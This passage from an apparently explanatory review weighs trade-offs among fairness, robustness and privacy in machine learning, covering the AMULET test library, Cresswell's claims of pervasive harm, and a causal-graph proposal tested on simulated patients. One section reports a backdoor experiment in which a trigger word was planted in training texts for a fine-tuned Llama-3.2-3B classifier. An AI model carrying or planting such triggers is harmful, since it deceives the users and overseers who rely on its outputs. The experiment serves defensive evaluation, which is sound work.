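If predictions are this uncertain, making tests easier to run may help more. Waheed and colleagues built the software library AMULET for this purpose. It measures robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, membership inference at a false-positive rate of 1%, and fairness gaps including parity and equalised odds. It also tests for hidden triggers, stolen models, and attacks that infer personal attributes, reconstruct data or reveal the make-up of a training set. The bank could train a classifier with and without DP-SGD and run the same tests on both.

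The library's own checks offer some support for the role of overfitting. A well-trained network was not vulnerable to membership inference, so Waheed and colleagues overfitted one until it was 94% accurate on training images and 77% on new ones. The attack then found 2.7% of the training images, compared with 1% for guessing.

They also used it to test whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer someone's race or sex from a model's outputs, a question the framework in *SoK* had left open. The shared factors suggested that it would become harder, although Duddu and colleagues expected the effect to depend on how adversarial training changed the difference between groups. On census data, the attack's accuracy rose slightly, from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex. On face photographs, accuracy for race rose and then fell as the perturbation radius grew, while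 accuracy for sex hardly changed. Waheed and colleagues treat changes below 5 points as insignificant and draw no firm conclusion, partly because the face networks never became very robust.

Another experiment shows why a single yes-or-no answer can mislead. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify film reviews. They planted a trigger word in some of the 67,349 training texts, so that any text with that word would get the label they chose. DP-SGD isn't designed to prevent this, but it limits the influence of individual records. The table shows how often the trigger worked:

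| Altered training texts | No privacy (%) | ε = 8 (%) | ε = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Private training appears to prevent the attack when 67 texts are altered but not when 3,367 are, so testing only one of these amounts would be misleading. Waheed and colleagues attribute the difference to the privacy guarantee weakening for groups of records. But at ε = 1, the guarantee lets 67 records change a probability by a factor of up to e^67, or about 10²⁹, which is effectively no protection. The protection seen at 67 texts must therefore come from practical effects of clipping and noise that the guarantee doesn't cover.

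AMULET can't yet apply two defences during the same training run. It can measure the side effects of each of the bank's three methods, but not whether the methods conflict when combined.

### Harm in every direction

Cresswell argues that researchers should stop improving one or two goals in isolation. He adds explainability and estimates of a model's uncertainty to fairness, robustness and privacy, which makes ten pairs of goals. For every pair, he finds cases in which pursuing either goal harmed the other. Because he considered only a few methods for each goal and still found harm in all 20 directions, he concludes that harmful interactions are pervasive.

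He chose harmful examples on purpose, to manage risk, and acknowledges that helpful interactions exist. One example in each direction shows that harm is possible, but not how common it is. If only one experiment in ten found harm, and researchers had run 50 independent experiments in each direction, a reviewer looking for harm would still have about a 90% chance of finding it in all 20 directions. For each of the six effects that fairness, robustness and privacy can have on one another, at least one experiment found little harm or even a benefit. For example, Berrada and colleagues' private X-ray models were about as fair as ordinary ones.

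He also seems to name the wrong attack in one of his examples. As evidence that private training makes models easier to fool, he reports that the success of membership inference rose from 19% to 95%. He probably means adversarial examples, since the passage is about them and DP-SGD is a defence against membership inference.

His recommendations are sensible even if harm is less common than he thinks. He wants shared benchmarks that measure every goal at once, on data with small groups, private information and ambiguous cases. He proposes a searchable register of known interactions. The bank should rank its goals before it starts, and after each change it should check all of them as well as accuracy, which would catch even rare harms.

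A fair test of his claim would sample pairs of methods without regard to their results, then measure how often one weakens the other. If harm were rare, or if studies of single goals reliably predicted it, the case for studying all the goals together would be much weaker. As a partial answer, 22 of the 30 new combinations that Duddu and colleagues tested worked with no loss of protection. But many of those involved explanations or watermarks that barely affect the model, so this rate may be too optimistic for methods that compete during training.

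### Conflicting invariances

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that trade-offs arise because each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when something changes. Fairness requires this when a person's group changes, robustness when the setting in which people use the model changes, and privacy when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data. Training for accuracy, however, rewards a model for using any pattern that helps, including patterns that depend on the group, the setting or a single record.

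A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair, adversarially robust and private. These requirements conflict only because the bank also wants accurate answers.

Binkyte and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. A hospital, for example, could keep the links between age and a prediction that reflect real medical risk and remove only those it considers unfair. They argue that some causal knowledge becomes necessary when a model has to meet several requirements at once.

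They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients in three hospitals. The task is to predict who will return within 30 days. Age affects a laboratory result, which affects the risk of returning, and they count this path as legitimate. Age also affects the risk directly and through the type of insurance, and they count both of these paths as unfair. Each hospital's policies affect the risk too, and each hospital's equipment leaves an artefact in the data that has no effect on patients. They compared five methods:

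| Method | Inputs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Age, laboratory result, insurance, artefact | Nothing |
| Privacy | The same four | Random noise on every input |
| Fairness | Laboratory result, insurance, artefact | A parity penalty |
| Partly causal | Laboratory result, insurance, artefact | Records with altered insurance, and four extra simulated hospitals |
| Causal | Laboratory result, hospital | Nothing |

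The causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The partly causal model scored best on robustness, and the other three each did well on at most two measures.

The test favours the causal model in several ways, most of which Binkyte and colleagues disclose. The model's designers know the true graph, which a real bank would have to work out or guess. They also know which paths are unfair, a judgement that can't be made from data alone. Privacy here means that an attacker can't infer a patient's insurance, and fairness means that predictions don't depend on insurance, so leaving insurance out improves both. The explainability score is the share of variation in predictions that comes from the laboratory result and the hospital, which are the causal model's only inputs.

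Its lead in accuracy is more surprising, because the model doesn't use age or insurance, which affect the risk in the simulation. The lead may arise because only this model had the hospital as an input. An ordinary model with that input would be a fairer comparison.

The bank's goals are also different. Robustness in the simulation means coping with an unfamiliar hospital, and Binkyte and colleagues didn't attack the models with adversarial examples or membership inference. They cite Tople and colleagues (2020), who found that causal models resist membership inference better and need less noise for the same privacy guarantee, but the simulation doesn't test either finding. The causal model would also keep any difference between age groups that comes through the laboratory result. If the bank's regulator insisted on equal approval rates, a causal graph could help explain the remaining gap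 but wouldn't close it. Binkyte and colleagues accept that causal knowledge can't settle such disagreements about values, and that strong privacy may unavoidably make models somewhat less useful.

Wu and colleagues trained image classifiers with both a privacy guarantee and certified robustness without using a causal graph, which is a counterexample to the claim that causal knowledge is necessary. The more modest claim, that causal knowledge reduces trade-offs, needs a harder test. Researchers could give every method the same inputs, vary the strength of each causal link, and introduce some errors into the graph. If well-tuned methods without a graph reached the same Pareto frontier, or if small errors eliminated the advantage, either result would count against this claim.
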